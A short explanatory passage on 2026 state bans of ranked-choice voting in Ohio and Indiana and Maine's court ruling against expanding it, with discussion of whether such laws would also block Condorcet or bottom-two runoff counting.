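Many states are also narrowing the choice. Ohio became the 19th state to ban ranked-choice voting in March 2026, a month after Indiana, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). Ohio cities can still adopt it under their constitutional home-rule powers, but those that do lose local-government funds from the state under the Ohio Revised Code's *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026). The split is largely partisan, with Republican legislators voting almost unanimously for most of the bans examined in the University of Illinois IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting*.

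In April 2026, Maine's highest court advised that the state constitution does not allow IRV in general elections for governor and the legislature. Maine still uses it for Congress, president and some primaries (Ballotpedia, *Maine Supreme Court says bill expanding ranked-choice voting is unconstitutional*, 2026). IRV is still spreading elsewhere. Longmont, Colorado, voted to adopt it in November (Sumpter, *A big night for ranked choice voting*, FairVote, 2026).

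These laws may block the alternatives too. The Maine court reasoned that a plurality requirement means "the person receiving the most votes" wins, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Supreme Court Rules Against Expanded Ranked-Choice Voting* (2026). A Condorcet rule can elect the candidate with the fewest first choices, so it would probably face the same objection. Ohio's ban covers "ranked choice voting or instant runoff voting", so it might also apply to counting the same ballots by bottom-two runoff.
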